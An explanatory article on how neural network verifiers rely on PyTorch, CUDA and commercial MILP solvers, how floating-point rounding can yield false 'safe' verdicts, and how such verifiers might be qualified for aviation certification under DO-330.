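# Trusting PyTorch, CUDA and commercial MILP solvers inside neural network verifier tool chains

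## What a neural network verifier is built on

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a neural network for every input in a given region. It reasons about the whole region at once, whereas testing covers only a sample of inputs. Researchers have written more than a dozen verifiers, and since 2020 the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run them on shared benchmarks. Part of their appeal is for certification. If a network is to help fly an aircraft, a proof that it never gives a certain kind of wrong advice would be better evidence than a long list of passed tests.

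Most verifiers do little arithmetic themselves. They pass it to PyTorch, a machine-learning library that uses NVIDIA's CUDA libraries to run calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), or to a commercial optimizer such as Gurobi, whose source code is not public. An error anywhere in that software can produce a "proof" of something false, so anyone who wants to use the proof needs a reason to trust it. There are three main ways to provide one: qualify the verifier and its libraries as a single tool; demand evidence for each library, or replace it with one that has such evidence; or trust none of the libraries and check every result with a small separate program. Choosing between them requires some understanding of what the libraries do.

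### The verification problem

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a property as a pair: a precondition $P$ on the network's inputs and a postcondition $Q$ on its outputs. The verifier must decide whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f^*(x)).$$

Verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, so they analyze the translated network $f^*$ rather than the trained network $f$. The property usually comes in a second file, in the VNN-LIB format. The verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$, or shows that none exists.

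*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives two typical properties. The first is for ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. When an intruder is distant and much slower than the own aircraft, the network's score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. The second, local robustness, requires the network to give the same class to a chosen image and to every image that differs from it by at most $\epsilon$ in each pixel. It suits images because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in general.

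A verifier checks whether a counterexample to a property exists, so "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that the property holds and "sat" means that it fails. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University and partners, uses both terms and adds "unknown" and "timeout" for properties that it cannot settle.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

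$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \max(0, z_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, z_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If each input ranges over $[-1, 1]$, the largest value $y$ can reach is 2, so the property $y \le 2.5$ is true.

Bound propagation is the way to attempt a proof that takes the least computation. It works layer by layer, computing an interval that contains every value each neuron can take over the input region. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, so $z_1$ lies in $[-1,1]+[-1,1]=[-2,2]$. Subtracting an interval means adding its negation, which here is also $[-1,1]$, so $z_2$ lies in $[-2,2]$ as well. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of these intervals shows that $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie in $[0,2]$. Their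 sum therefore lies in $[0,4]$.

Four is more than 2.5, so this attempt fails. The interval is correct, because it contains every possible output, but it is too wide. $h_1$ can reach 2 only when $x_2$ is 1, and $h_2$ only when $x_2$ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. Interval arithmetic misses this because it does not track the input that the two neurons share. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the same loss of precision with $x-x$, which is always 0 but which interval arithmetic puts in $[-2,2]$ when $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$. Better verifiers carry linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer, which recovers much of the lost precision but takes more computation.

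The other classical method writes the network down as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). A MILP solver optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to integers. ReLU has a kink, so no set of linear constraints alone can describe it exactly, and the encoding adds a binary variable $a$ that records which side of the kink the neuron is on. For a neuron whose input $z$ lies in $[-2,2]$ the constraints are

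$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le 2a, \qquad h \le z + 2(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

The constraints encode the two cases of ReLU. If $a=1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h=z$, and the first then requires $z\ge 0$. If $a=0$, the first and third force $h=0$, and the second then requires $z\le 0$.

Both 2s in the encoding came from bound propagation, so the MILP method already depends on it. If a rounding error or a bug had given 1.9 as the upper limit of $z_1$, the third constraint would become $h_1 \le 1.9a_1$. This would rule out the input $(1,1)$, where $h_1$ equals 2, and even a perfect solver would then be solving a problem that omits that input.

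Branch and bound joins the methods properly. It splits a problem into cases and bounds each one until all are settled. Start by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Adding the third and fourth constraints gives $2h \le z+2$, or $h \le z/2+1$. Applied to both neurons, this yields

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z_1+z_2}{2}+2 \;=\; x_1+2 \;\le\; 3.$$

That improves on 4 but still exceeds 2.5, so the first neuron has to be split:

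- With $a_1=0$, $h_1$ is zero and $y=h_2\le 2$. This case is finished.
- With $a_1=1$, $h_1=x_1+x_2$, and the relaxed bound on $y$ is still 3, at the input $(1,1)$. The second neuron needs a split too.
  - With $a_2=0$, $y=x_1+x_2\le 2$.
  - With $a_2=1$, $y=(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1\le 2$.

Every case now has a bound below 2.5, which completes the proof. A MILP solver runs this kind of search internally, on the binary variables. A GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN runs the search in its own code, bounding the cases by propagation and processing many at once.

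A verifier is complete if it can in principle settle every instance, by proof or by counterexample. With $n$ undecided neurons there may be $2^n$ cases, and the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance. This is a large part of why verifier developers use the fastest arithmetic and best commercial solvers they can get.

### From the query down to the processor

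On the GPU path, the verifier first reads the two files with the help of various Python packages and rebuilds the network in PyTorch. To bound a layer it separates the weight matrix $W$ into its positive entries $W^+$ and its negative entries $W^-$. If $l$ and $u$ hold the lower and upper limits of the layer's inputs, the upper limits of its outputs are $W^+u+W^-l$. In the example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

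Each product is one line of Python. PyTorch passes the operation to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear algebra library, or to cuDNN if the layer is a convolution. The library selects a GPU program, the CUDA runtime launches it, and the graphics driver sends it to the GPU. The results return through the same layers, and the verifier compares them with the threshold.

CUDA had five components at its launch in 2007 and has more than 900 in version 13.2, according to a post on GPU environments by Anaconda, a company that distributes Python software. The pieces of the stack also have their own version numbers. In *Cuda and Torch install via pip vs. conda*, a post on PyTorch's forum, a user lists the packages of a working PyTorch 2.6 installation, with separate entries for cuBLAS, cuDNN, the CUDA runtime and NVIDIA's run-time compiler.

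The MILP path has fewer layers. MIPVerify, a verifier written in Julia, states its constraints through JuMP, a modelling interface that supports many solvers. If the user picks Gurobi, a wrapper called Gurobi.jl translates the constraints into Gurobi calls. The wrapper uses ready-made Gurobi binaries by default, though the JuMP documentation explains how to use a local installation instead. The solver then runs its own branch and bound in floating-point arithmetic on the CPU and returns a status, such as "infeasible", which the verifier translates into "safe". The solver accepts points that violate a constraint by up to a small tolerance, so its "feasible" and "infeasible" differ slightly from the exact mathematical definitions.

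### What the current verifiers need

Verifiers vary a good deal in how much they depend on either path. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2024, is built mainly on PyTorch. Its bound-propagation library, auto_LiRPA, requires PyTorch 2.0 or later, according to the library's *Installation* page. α,β-CROWN depends less on solvers. According to its *Instructions for running the VNN-COMP benchmarks*, four of the competition's benchmarks need a Gurobi licence and one needs CPLEX, IBM's commercial solver. NeuralSAT also uses the GPU, and adds a MILP step that tries to determine which side of the kink a neuron is on before this has to be guessed during the search.

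Of the well-known tools, Marabou relies least on outside software. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a CPU program with its own engine for the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Gurobi is optional, and is useful for some of the bound-tightening passes and for a mode that encodes the whole query as a MILP. ERAN, developed by a research group at ETH Zurich, is at the other extreme. Its listed dependencies include a C compiler, several numerical libraries, TensorFlow (Google's counterpart to PyTorch) and Gurobi's Python interface. Bak's *nnenum* uses no commercial software and solves linear programs with the free library GLPK.

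PyRAT, which the French research organization CEA has developed since 2019, can run with or without a GPU. Tsao and Talbot point out in their July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, that the GPU version relies on PyTorch.

| Verifier | Needs | Optional, or needed only for some tasks | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Python 3.11+, PyTorch 2.0+ | GPU; Gurobi for four VNN-COMP benchmarks; CPLEX for one | α,β-CROWN, auto_LiRPA |
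| NeuralSAT | Python 3, linear programming | GPU; MILP step for settling neurons | NeuralSAT |
| PyRAT | Python | PyTorch, for the GPU version | Lemesle and colleagues, Tsao and Talbot |
| Marabou | CPU; its own simplex engine | Gurobi | Wu and colleagues |
| MIPVerify | Julia 1.6+, JuMP, one supported solver | Gurobi, with HiGHS as an open-source alternative | MIPVerify |
| ERAN | Python 3.6+, TensorFlow, NumPy, ELINA, GMP, MPFR, cddlib, Gurobi's Python interface | CUDA | ETH Zurich |
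| nnenum | Python 3, GLPK, ONNX runtime | Attack library for finding counterexamples | Bak |

The table understates the amount of software involved because packages install other packages. *Working docker with abcrown* (Girard, 2023) contains a recipe for installing several verifiers side by side. It lists sixteen packages for α,β-CROWN, five of which, including PyTorch, are also needed by PyRAT. That count excludes whatever those packages install in turn. According to a comment in the recipe, the resulting installation contains versions of two further libraries, Pillow and networkx, that differ from those PyRAT or nnenum expects.

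Two of the eleven come from specific commits in public code repositories rather than numbered releases. One is onnx2pytorch, which converts the ONNX file into a PyTorch network. This small program is easy to overlook, but if it mistranslates a layer, the verdict will apply to a different network from the one in the file, even if every library beneath it works correctly.

Versions matter because evidence about a tool is evidence about one version of it. Ecosyste.ms' *cherrywoods / eran*, a catalogue entry for a modified copy of ERAN, lists ten direct Python dependencies, eight of them with no version limit, so two people who install it a year apart may well get different software. The developers of Vehicle, a language for writing network specifications, considered α,β-CROWN as a back end in April 2023 but rejected it. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* page gives limited compatibility and a lack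 of versioning or distribution as the reasons. α,β-CROWN's instructions from January 2025 fix the package versions in its environment file but still recommend running the latest verifier code, which is sensible for research but awkward for certification.

The verifier itself can be tiny by comparison. NeuralSAT 0.2.17 is a 1.2-megabyte download. Download size is a crude measure of code, but it gives a rough idea of how little of the running software NeuralSAT's developers wrote.

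### Why computer arithmetic needs care

The proof by hand used exact numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit "single precision" format common in machine learning keeps about seven decimal digits, and 64-bit "double precision" keeps about sixteen. After each operation the processor rounds the result to a number it can store, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In an example from Tsao and Talbot, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes to 0.6000000000000001 in double precision, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ comes to 0.6.

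The discrepancy need not be so small. In single precision, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1.$$

Suppose these are the terms of an upper bound and the property is that the output stays below 0.5. Summing them in the first order gives a bound of 0, so the verifier reports "safe", even though the output can reach 1 in exact arithmetic. Terms that differ this much in magnitude are rare in trained networks, but a matrix product in a real network may add up thousands of terms, in an order determined by the library. PyTorch also has settings that reduce precision to increase speed.

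The standard remedy is directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the computed interval still contains the exact value. In the example, 100,000,001 rounds down to 100,000,000 and up to 100,000,008, and the final interval is $[0,8]$. This interval is loose, but it contains the true value 1, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a wrong answer.

Rounding also makes the word "sound" ambiguous. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it does not, but "the network" could mean either the real-number model or the network as executed on a particular machine. If the deployed program sums in the first order above, its output is 0, and "safe" is correct for that machine. On hardware that sums in the second order, the output is 1. Cordeiro and colleagues list this mismatch between real numbers in verification and floating-point numbers in the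 implementation among the field's open problems.

PyRAT is sound for the real-number model when it uses directed rounding, but Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode runs only on the CPU and that users can switch it off for speed. PyTorch offers no control over the rounding direction, as Tsao and Talbot point out, so PyRAT has no such guarantee on the GPU. Serre, Müller and colleagues wrote their own linear algebra functions for ERAN's GPU code, partly to keep it sound under floating-point arithmetic (*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*). ETH Zurich claims that all of ERAN is sound under floating-point arithmetic except the linear and mixed-integer solver that two of its analyses call.

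### Wrong verdicts and what they cost

A verifier can fail in several ways, some much easier to notice than others. A timeout or an "unknown" result visibly leaves the property open. In a false alarm, the verifier reports a violation that does not exist. This wastes an engineer's time, but the report comes with a counterexample, and running the network once on that input usually exposes the mistake. In a false safe verdict, the verifier reports that the property holds when it does not, and there is no input to test. Unless the verifier also produces a record of its reasoning, users can catch the error only by finding a counterexample independently or repeating the proof by other means, and they have little reason to do either if they believe they already have a proof.

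NeuralSAT's developers say that bugs in their code, since fixed, gave unsound results at VNN-COMP in 2023. These were ordinary programming errors in the verifier itself, so perfect libraries would not have prevented them.

Tsao and Talbot looked for errors that the arithmetic might have caused. They took nine instances with known answers from a VNN-COMP benchmark and gave each verifier five minutes per instance. They also switched off the attack routines that many verifiers run first to find counterexamples quickly. On two small instances that have counterexamples, PyRAT's GPU version and α,β-CROWN on the CPU both wrongly answered "safe" each time. On the GPU, α,β-CROWN wrongly answered "safe" once and "unknown" once. In the competition, with attacks on and a MILP solver in use, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark.

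Tsao and Talbot blame floating-point rounding. Their experiment makes that plausible but doesn't rule out other causes, such as a bug or an unsuitable setting. The natural control would be PyRAT on the CPU with directed rounding, but it timed out on both instances, so the experiment didn't show that careful rounding yields the right answer. The result shows that an attack routine can hide a fault in the proving part of a verifier, because a quickly found counterexample ends the run before the faulty part returns an answer.

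### Tool qualification

Certification authorities faced a version of this problem with compilers, code generators and test tools long before neural networks. Their response is tool qualification, which means showing that a software tool can be relied on for a stated use in a certified project. In aviation the governing document is DO-330, which defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do. A compiler can insert a fault into flight software, whereas a verifier only examines the network and can miss an existing fault by wrongly reporting that the network is safe. DO-330 also has rules for external components, its term for code that a tool uses but its developer does not control, such as a library or an operating-system routine. For α,β-CROWN these include PyTorch, cuBLAS, cuDNN and the graphics driver, and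 for MIPVerify they include the solver, which does nearly all the computation.

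## The view that the verifier is qualified as a whole

The simplest approach is to treat PyTorch, CUDA and Gurobi as part of the environment in which the verifier runs. An engineer who qualifies a test tool on Windows usually records the Windows version and tests the tool there, without qualifying Windows itself. On this view, an engineer qualifying a verifier would likewise record the exact versions of PyTorch, CUDA and Gurobi, then test whether the verifier as a whole gives the right verdicts.

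There are technical reasons for this view as well as convenience. A certification project relies on the verifier's verdicts, not on individual matrix products, so a fault in cuBLAS matters only if it can change a verdict. Tests of the installed verifier use the same driver, compiled libraries and GPU that will later produce the evidence. They can also catch faults between components, such as a layer mistranslated by onnx2pytorch, which separate tests of PyTorch and cuBLAS would miss.

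### How strict the qualification has to be

DO-330 takes the required level from another document, which for airborne software is DO-178C. DO-178C sorts tools by how the applicant (the company seeking approval) wants to use their output. *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide for tool users and suppliers (Pothon, 2013), explains the criteria. A code generator falls under criterion 1 because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software. A verification tool falls under criterion 3 if the applicant claims credit only for checks on the item the tool examined, and under criterion 2 if the applicant also uses the result to drop or reduce another check.

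The level depends as well on how much harm the airborne software could do, from level A (the most critical) to level D. The European regulator accepts DO-330 as a method of tool qualification, and the resulting levels appear in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017):

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
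| Output becomes part of the software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Verification that also replaces another check (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Verification only (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a verifier proves that a collision-avoidance network never gives a certain kind of wrong advice. If the applicant uses the proof only as evidence that the network meets that requirement, the verifier needs TQL-5. If the applicant also uses the proof to justify skipping some tests of level A software, the verifier falls under criterion 2 and needs TQL-4. Pothon describes DO-178C as a series of filters, each of which may catch errors that the others miss. A criterion 2 tool removes one filter, so it must meet a higher standard.

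A less common use of a verifier would require much stricter qualification. Pothon groups tools that generate configuration files or parameter data with code generators. If a project loaded a verifier's computed limits for a safe input region into an on-board monitor, an error in those limits would directly enter the flight software, so the verifier could need qualification at TQL-1.

### What the rules on external components require

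DO-330's requirements for external components are strictest at TQL-1. According to Pothon, the tool's design description should identify the interface to every external component. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the review of the tool's architecture must also confirm that these interfaces are identified correctly. At TQL-1 only, the developer must also show that tests derived from the tool's written requirements exercise both the interface and the functionality of each external function the tool uses.

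For α,β-CROWN at TQL-1, someone would have to list every PyTorch operation the verifier calls and identify tests that exercise each one. At TQL-2, a correct list would be enough. At TQL-4, which a verifier might be assigned, the developer may still have to mention the libraries when describing the architecture, but these objectives don't require anyone to review the list or test what is on it. At TQL-5, the applicant doesn't need a design description.

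*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, also supports this reading of DO-330. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-330 level by level. In their version, the premise that the external component interface is "correctly and completely defined" first appears at TQL-2. They find that TQL-1 adds no premises about the tool's correctness but differs in how much confidence the evidence gives. Pothon's extra testing rule fits that pattern, since Holloway and Graydon count test coverage among the grounds for confidence.

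So the objectives written specifically for external components don't apply to PyTorch or Gurobi when a project uses them only for verification. They still get some scrutiny, because they have to work when the applicant tests the verifier.

### Testing the verifier where it will run

In DO-330, a tool's operational environment is the setting in which a project uses it. Pothon compares this to the target computer of ordinary avionics software. The user writes the tool operational requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do, then installs the tool in the operational environment and tests it against them. To validate the tool, the user also reviews whether the requirements are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and runs the tool to confirm that it meets the project's needs, including any missing from the requirements.

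For a verifier of ACAS Xu networks, the requirements might specify the supported layer types, the largest network, the property format and the meaning of each verdict. The environment record would list the GPU model, the driver, the CUDA and PyTorch versions, and the solver with its tolerance settings. The tests would use networks and properties with known answers, including properties that fail by a narrow margin.

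The most important requirement, that the verifier never gives a false safe verdict, is hard to test. Holloway and Graydon explain that, from TQL-4 upwards, the applicant needs evidence that the operational requirements are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. Verifiability has caused some confusion because, as FAS's *Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) points out, DO-330 includes it in the objective but omits it from the matching activity. No finite set of tests can verify the requirement on false safe verdicts for every possible network. A sensible applicant would restrict that requirement to the architecture and kinds of property that the project uses, which would make the tests more representative, though still not exhaustive.

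At TQL-5, the user can do nearly all of this alone. The committee that wrote DO-330 did not want to set stricter requirements for ordinary verification tools, and Pothon says an applicant should still be able to qualify one without any data from its developer. In principle, a company could therefore qualify a research verifier at TQL-5 even if the university group that wrote it had kept no development plans.

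Missing data makes one task harder. At every level, the applicant must analyze the tool's known problems and decide whether they affect its operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult without the supplier's help, but the committee wanted applicants to look for limitations that might reduce the credit they could claim. For a verifier, a useful analysis would have to cover the libraries too. PyTorch has a public bug tracker, but users of a closed-source solver depend on what its supplier publishes.

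Suppliers of conventional analysis tools already sell much of the evidence for whole-tool qualification. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kit* (2025) contains functional requirements, test cases, a table linking the two, and software to run the tests. It is meant to show that a static analyser such as Astrée works correctly in the customer's own setting. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* does a similar job for Simulink and Polyspace tools, with each kit tied to specific versions. Suppliers could plausibly sell a similar kit for a neural network verifier if there were enough demand.

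### Commercial tools and missing paperwork

DO-330 has a section on commercial off-the-shelf tools, which suppliers develop for a general market rather than to one customer's requirements. Under it, the supplier writes general operational requirements and verifies the tool against them. The user adds the limits and needs of the particular project and validates the tool against the combined requirements. The supplier is responsible for development and most verification, and the user for installation and dealings with the authority.

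This arrangement suits a company that sells a verifier and is willing to produce the paperwork. It suits a solver bought as a component less well, because Gurobi's developers write an optimizer for planners, traders and many others, without neural network properties in mind. On the whole-tool view this doesn't matter, because the verifier is the tool being qualified, and its supplier or user writes requirements about its verdicts.

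Missing supplier data becomes a problem at TQL-4, where the developer must describe all the tool's functions and verify that the tool complies. According to Pothon, the applicant can either produce the missing data or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the additional credit, which means the proof no longer replaces another check.

A tool can also move to a higher qualification level after a period of use. An applicant might first qualify a verifier at TQL-5 and keep a record of its use. If the other verification activities detected no errors over that period, the applicant could cite the record in support of TQL-4 and propose dropping the unnecessary activities. For neural networks, it would be difficult to keep one configuration in service long enough, because research verifiers change so often.

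### When a driver or solver changes

An applicant can reuse a qualified tool unchanged if its version, data, operational requirements and environment all stay the same and the new project doesn't need a higher qualification level. If only the operational environment changes, such as when a company upgrades a workstation, the user can assess the effect without the tool's developer. The user does this by showing that the environment in which the developer tested the tool still represents the one in use, and by reconsidering the user's own tests. A change to the tool itself calls for an impact analysis to identify what needs verifying again.

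A new graphics driver fits the description of an environment change well. A new Gurobi release is harder to classify. Users install it separately, as they do a driver, but it may search in a different order or handle tolerances differently. Either difference would change how MIPVerify proves a property, so the description fits such a release poorly.

At TQL-5, it makes little difference whether a change is classed as a change to the tool or to its operational environment, since the user should rerun the test suite either way. EASA also treats the two alike for verification tools that applicants qualified under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. After either kind of change, the applicant should analyze the impact and then reverify the tool or requalify it under DO-330. With an automated test suite, this might take a day or two of computing. Noticing that something has changed is the larger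 burden. The applicant would have to switch off automatic driver updates and fix the version of every package, including dependencies.

### The trial with Kind 2

The closest precedent for qualifying a verifier that relies on outside solvers is a trial with Kind 2, a model checker that tries to prove properties of control software. Kind 2 passes its logical queries to SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. MIPVerify similarly passes its constraints to Gurobi.

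NASA commissioned the work because formal methods tools had rarely undergone qualification. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the study from 2014 to 2016 with the University of Iowa, where Kind 2 was developed. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the qualification as simulated. The team produced the documents and test material to help applicants and authorities, so the trial is better evidence that such a package can be produced than that a regulator would approve it for a real aircraft.

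A talk by a team member during the project, *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015), comes closest to describing the solvers' role. It lists nine things a user has to accept before trusting a model checker's answer, including that the checker's own algorithms are correctly implemented and that any external libraries and tools it uses are correct. The condition on external tools covers CVC4 and Z3, the solvers behind Kind 2, so their correctness is assumed, as is that of the compiler and the computer.

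This fits the way people install the software. According to the documentation of a later version of Kind 2, users need a supported SMT solver on their system to run it. It also fits the whole-tool view, though it doesn't show whether the qualification package classed the solvers as part of the tool or of its environment. Either way, tests of Kind 2's proving engines would have run a solver, since every one of those engines calls one in Tinelli's diagram.

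The major SMT solvers had between 100,000 and 250,000 lines of optimized code, people were still finding bugs in mature ones, and Tinelli called their traditional qualification infeasible. The talk's example of traditional qualification was Alt-Ergo, a much smaller solver whose internal rules a French team had documented in detail for Airbus. Treating a solver as a black box inside a TQL-5 tool avoids that work, so Tinelli's objection does not rule out qualifying the verifier as a whole. This approach may not provide enough confidence, though, and the Kind 2 team evidently had doubts. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, also investigated proof certificates, which would let a project qualify a separate checker in place of Kind 2.

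A parallel NASA study, led by the software company Kestrel Technology, simulated the qualification of two other analysis tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. The researchers separately investigated how to reduce the risks of using formal tools in a chain, which suggests that they did not expect qualifying each tool on its own to answer every question about combinations.

### Other industries and guidance on machine learning

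The standards for cars and industrial equipment support a similar conclusion. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, bases the required confidence in a tool on whether a tool error could affect safety and how likely the project is to notice it. IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems generally, distinguishes tools that could put a fault into the product from tools that could only fail to reveal one. Neither classification depends on who wrote the code inside the tool. An applicant could therefore evaluate a verifier together with its copy of PyTorch, although a serious evaluation would have to consider how a PyTorch fault might produce a false "safe" verdict.

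Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, reuses evidence generated for aviation under DO-330 at TQL-5 to support ISO 26262's Confidence Level 3, the most demanding level, through a method called "validation of the software tool". This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows that whole-tool testing has a market outside aviation. The reasons for accepting such evidence are harder to find in the standards. The slides *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*, which compare all three schemes, describe the argument behind the requirements as typically implicit.

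Aviation guidance on machine learning concentrates on the learned component, which is the main subject of EASA's concept papers and of ARP6983/ED-324, the joint standard that the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing. It is also the subject of a NASA report intended to inform such standards, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat et al., 2024). The report identifies evidence about requirements, data, the trained model and the executable version made from it, and lists formal methods as one way to produce that evidence. It does not settle how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of criticality.

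None of this creates a special rule for PyTorch or a GPU that a project uses only to verify a network. DO-330 is the natural default, with the levels in the table above. EASA's 2017 document predates the agency's work on machine learning and doesn't distinguish a neural network verifier from any other verification tool.

### When the external component does the proving

The main objection is that DO-330 was written with different components in mind. Pothon's examples are routines for managing files, allocating memory and displaying messages. A failure in one of these will often crash the tool or produce obvious nonsense. But when cuBLAS returns an upper bound that is slightly too low, or Gurobi wrongly reports "infeasible", the verifier prints "safe" with no sign of an error. DO-330 dates from December 2011, about five years before PyTorch, and few people then would have expected a verification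 tool to rely on a general-purpose library for nearly all its computation.

The committee recognized that libraries could contain errors. One of DO-330's explanatory notes, on using a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one, addresses the risk that an error in a library the two tools share could affect both. This makes it harder to argue that external code is just part of the tool's environment.

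The best reply is that TQL-5 is no stricter about the developer's own code than about outside libraries. If α,β-CROWN's developers replaced every PyTorch routine with one they had written themselves, the TQL-5 evidence would still consist mainly of tests of the installed tool, and nobody would have to inspect the new routines. The level is low because a verification tool can't put an error into the aircraft, and because other checks might still find an error the tool missed.

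That reply works for TQL-5 but is much weaker at TQL-4, where the developer has to describe all the tool's functions. If Gurobi is an external component, MIPVerify's description could cover only writing the constraints, calling the solver and reading its answer. Marabou has its own simplex engine, so its developers would have to describe the search as well. A developer could therefore reduce the paperwork by moving the hardest part of the proof into someone else's closed-source program. The committee is unlikely to have intended this, and an authority would be entitled to ask about it.

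The argument that other checks will catch the verifier's errors may also be weaker for neural networks. Engineers can review ordinary flight software line by line, but they can't spot a wrong weight by reading a network's weights. They can still test the network, but if the verifier wrongly reports that it is safe on inputs those tests miss, there may be no other check to catch the error.

Much then depends on how the verifier is tested. In Tsao and Talbot's experiment, α,β-CROWN gave false safe verdicts when run without attacks or a MILP solver, and a whole-tool test in its competition configuration would have missed them. The TQL-5 objectives are meant to match the old DO-178B criterion that a tool meets its requirements "under normal operational conditions", but a user has no obvious way to tell when a rounding error has made conditions abnormal.

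The whole-tool view is therefore a fair reading of DO-330 for a verifier at TQL-5, and the easiest route to formal qualification. It is least convincing when a proof would replace other checks on highly critical software, which is also where the proof would be most valuable. An applicant who wants more assurance in that case can, without waiting for a stricter rule, apply the TQL-1 tests of external functions to the few PyTorch operations or solver features that its proofs depend on.

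## The view that qualification must reach the components

Tests of an installed verifier cover only some of the problems it will be used on. A solver takes a different path through its code on each problem, so it may run code that no test reached when it produces the proof a project relies on. If so, any component that can decide a verdict needs its own evidence, and a project should cut down or replace any component for which it cannot get that evidence.

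On this view, a component needs qualification only if a fault in it could turn a violated property into a "safe" verdict, as a fault in cuBLAS, Gurobi or the ONNX converter could. The attack routine is exempt because an engineer can check its counterexamples directly. The requirement applies regardless of who wrote the code. Goforth describes the same principle for flight software in *Certification of COTS Software In NASA Human Rated Flight Systems*, where NASA expects third-party code to meet the criteria it applies to its own. DO-330 requires less of verification tools, so the argument is about how much assurance a proof needs, not about the minimum the rules require.

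### How Alt-Ergo was qualified for Airbus

The best precedent is Alt-Ergo, an SMT solver of about 10,000 lines. Airbus wanted to use it with Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, to verify pre-flight inspection code for the A350. Tinelli described the work in 2015. The French research institute Inria wrote 65 pages on the modules to be qualified, including the inference rules that each module applies, with precise requirements in each section. The team also prepared a version of Alt-Ergo that produced traces for those requirements, and wrote about 600 tests of correctness and coverage.

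The package covered only version 0.94 of Alt-Ergo and only some of its features, including the propositional engine, quantifiers and arithmetic. The team disabled every feature it had not qualified, including reasoning about arrays, records and bit vectors. The work took two to three person-months and led the developers to review all their code and improve some of it. Any later version would need the same work.

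Alt-Ergo was an unusually good candidate for qualification. Its developers had written it in OCaml, in an almost purely functional style that stayed close to the formal description, and had a proof of its core in the Coq proof assistant. An engineer could compare a written rule directly with the code that applied it.

The major SMT solvers are 10 to 25 times as large, and Tinelli considered it infeasible to qualify them this way. Size alone does not quite establish that, because effort proportional to the code would be 20 to 75 person-months per version, which a large aircraft programme could fund. But the effort would probably grow faster than the code, because optimized code seldom resembles the rules it implements and its features interact. The developers would also release new versions during the work.

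Alt-Ergo's arithmetic rules concern rational numbers and integers, so a deduction is either valid or invalid. PyTorch and Gurobi use floating-point arithmetic, so a requirement for a matrix product or a bound has to include a permitted error, and someone also has to show that errors of that size cannot change the verifier's verdict.

### What PyTorch, CUDA and Gurobi can supply

Goforth reports that engineers on Exploration Flight Test 1, an uncrewed test of NASA's crew capsule, asked for this evidence late. They were considering three commercial products with no history of certification, and wanted requirements, design documents, source code, test records and a service history that included faults. Nearly all of this was proprietary, and nobody could predict when negotiations over access would end. Even with access, Goforth thought that reconciling the products with NASA's requirements would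 amount to writing the products from scratch. Flight software faces stricter rules than a verification tool, but it is reasonable to ask for the same evidence about a verifier's components.

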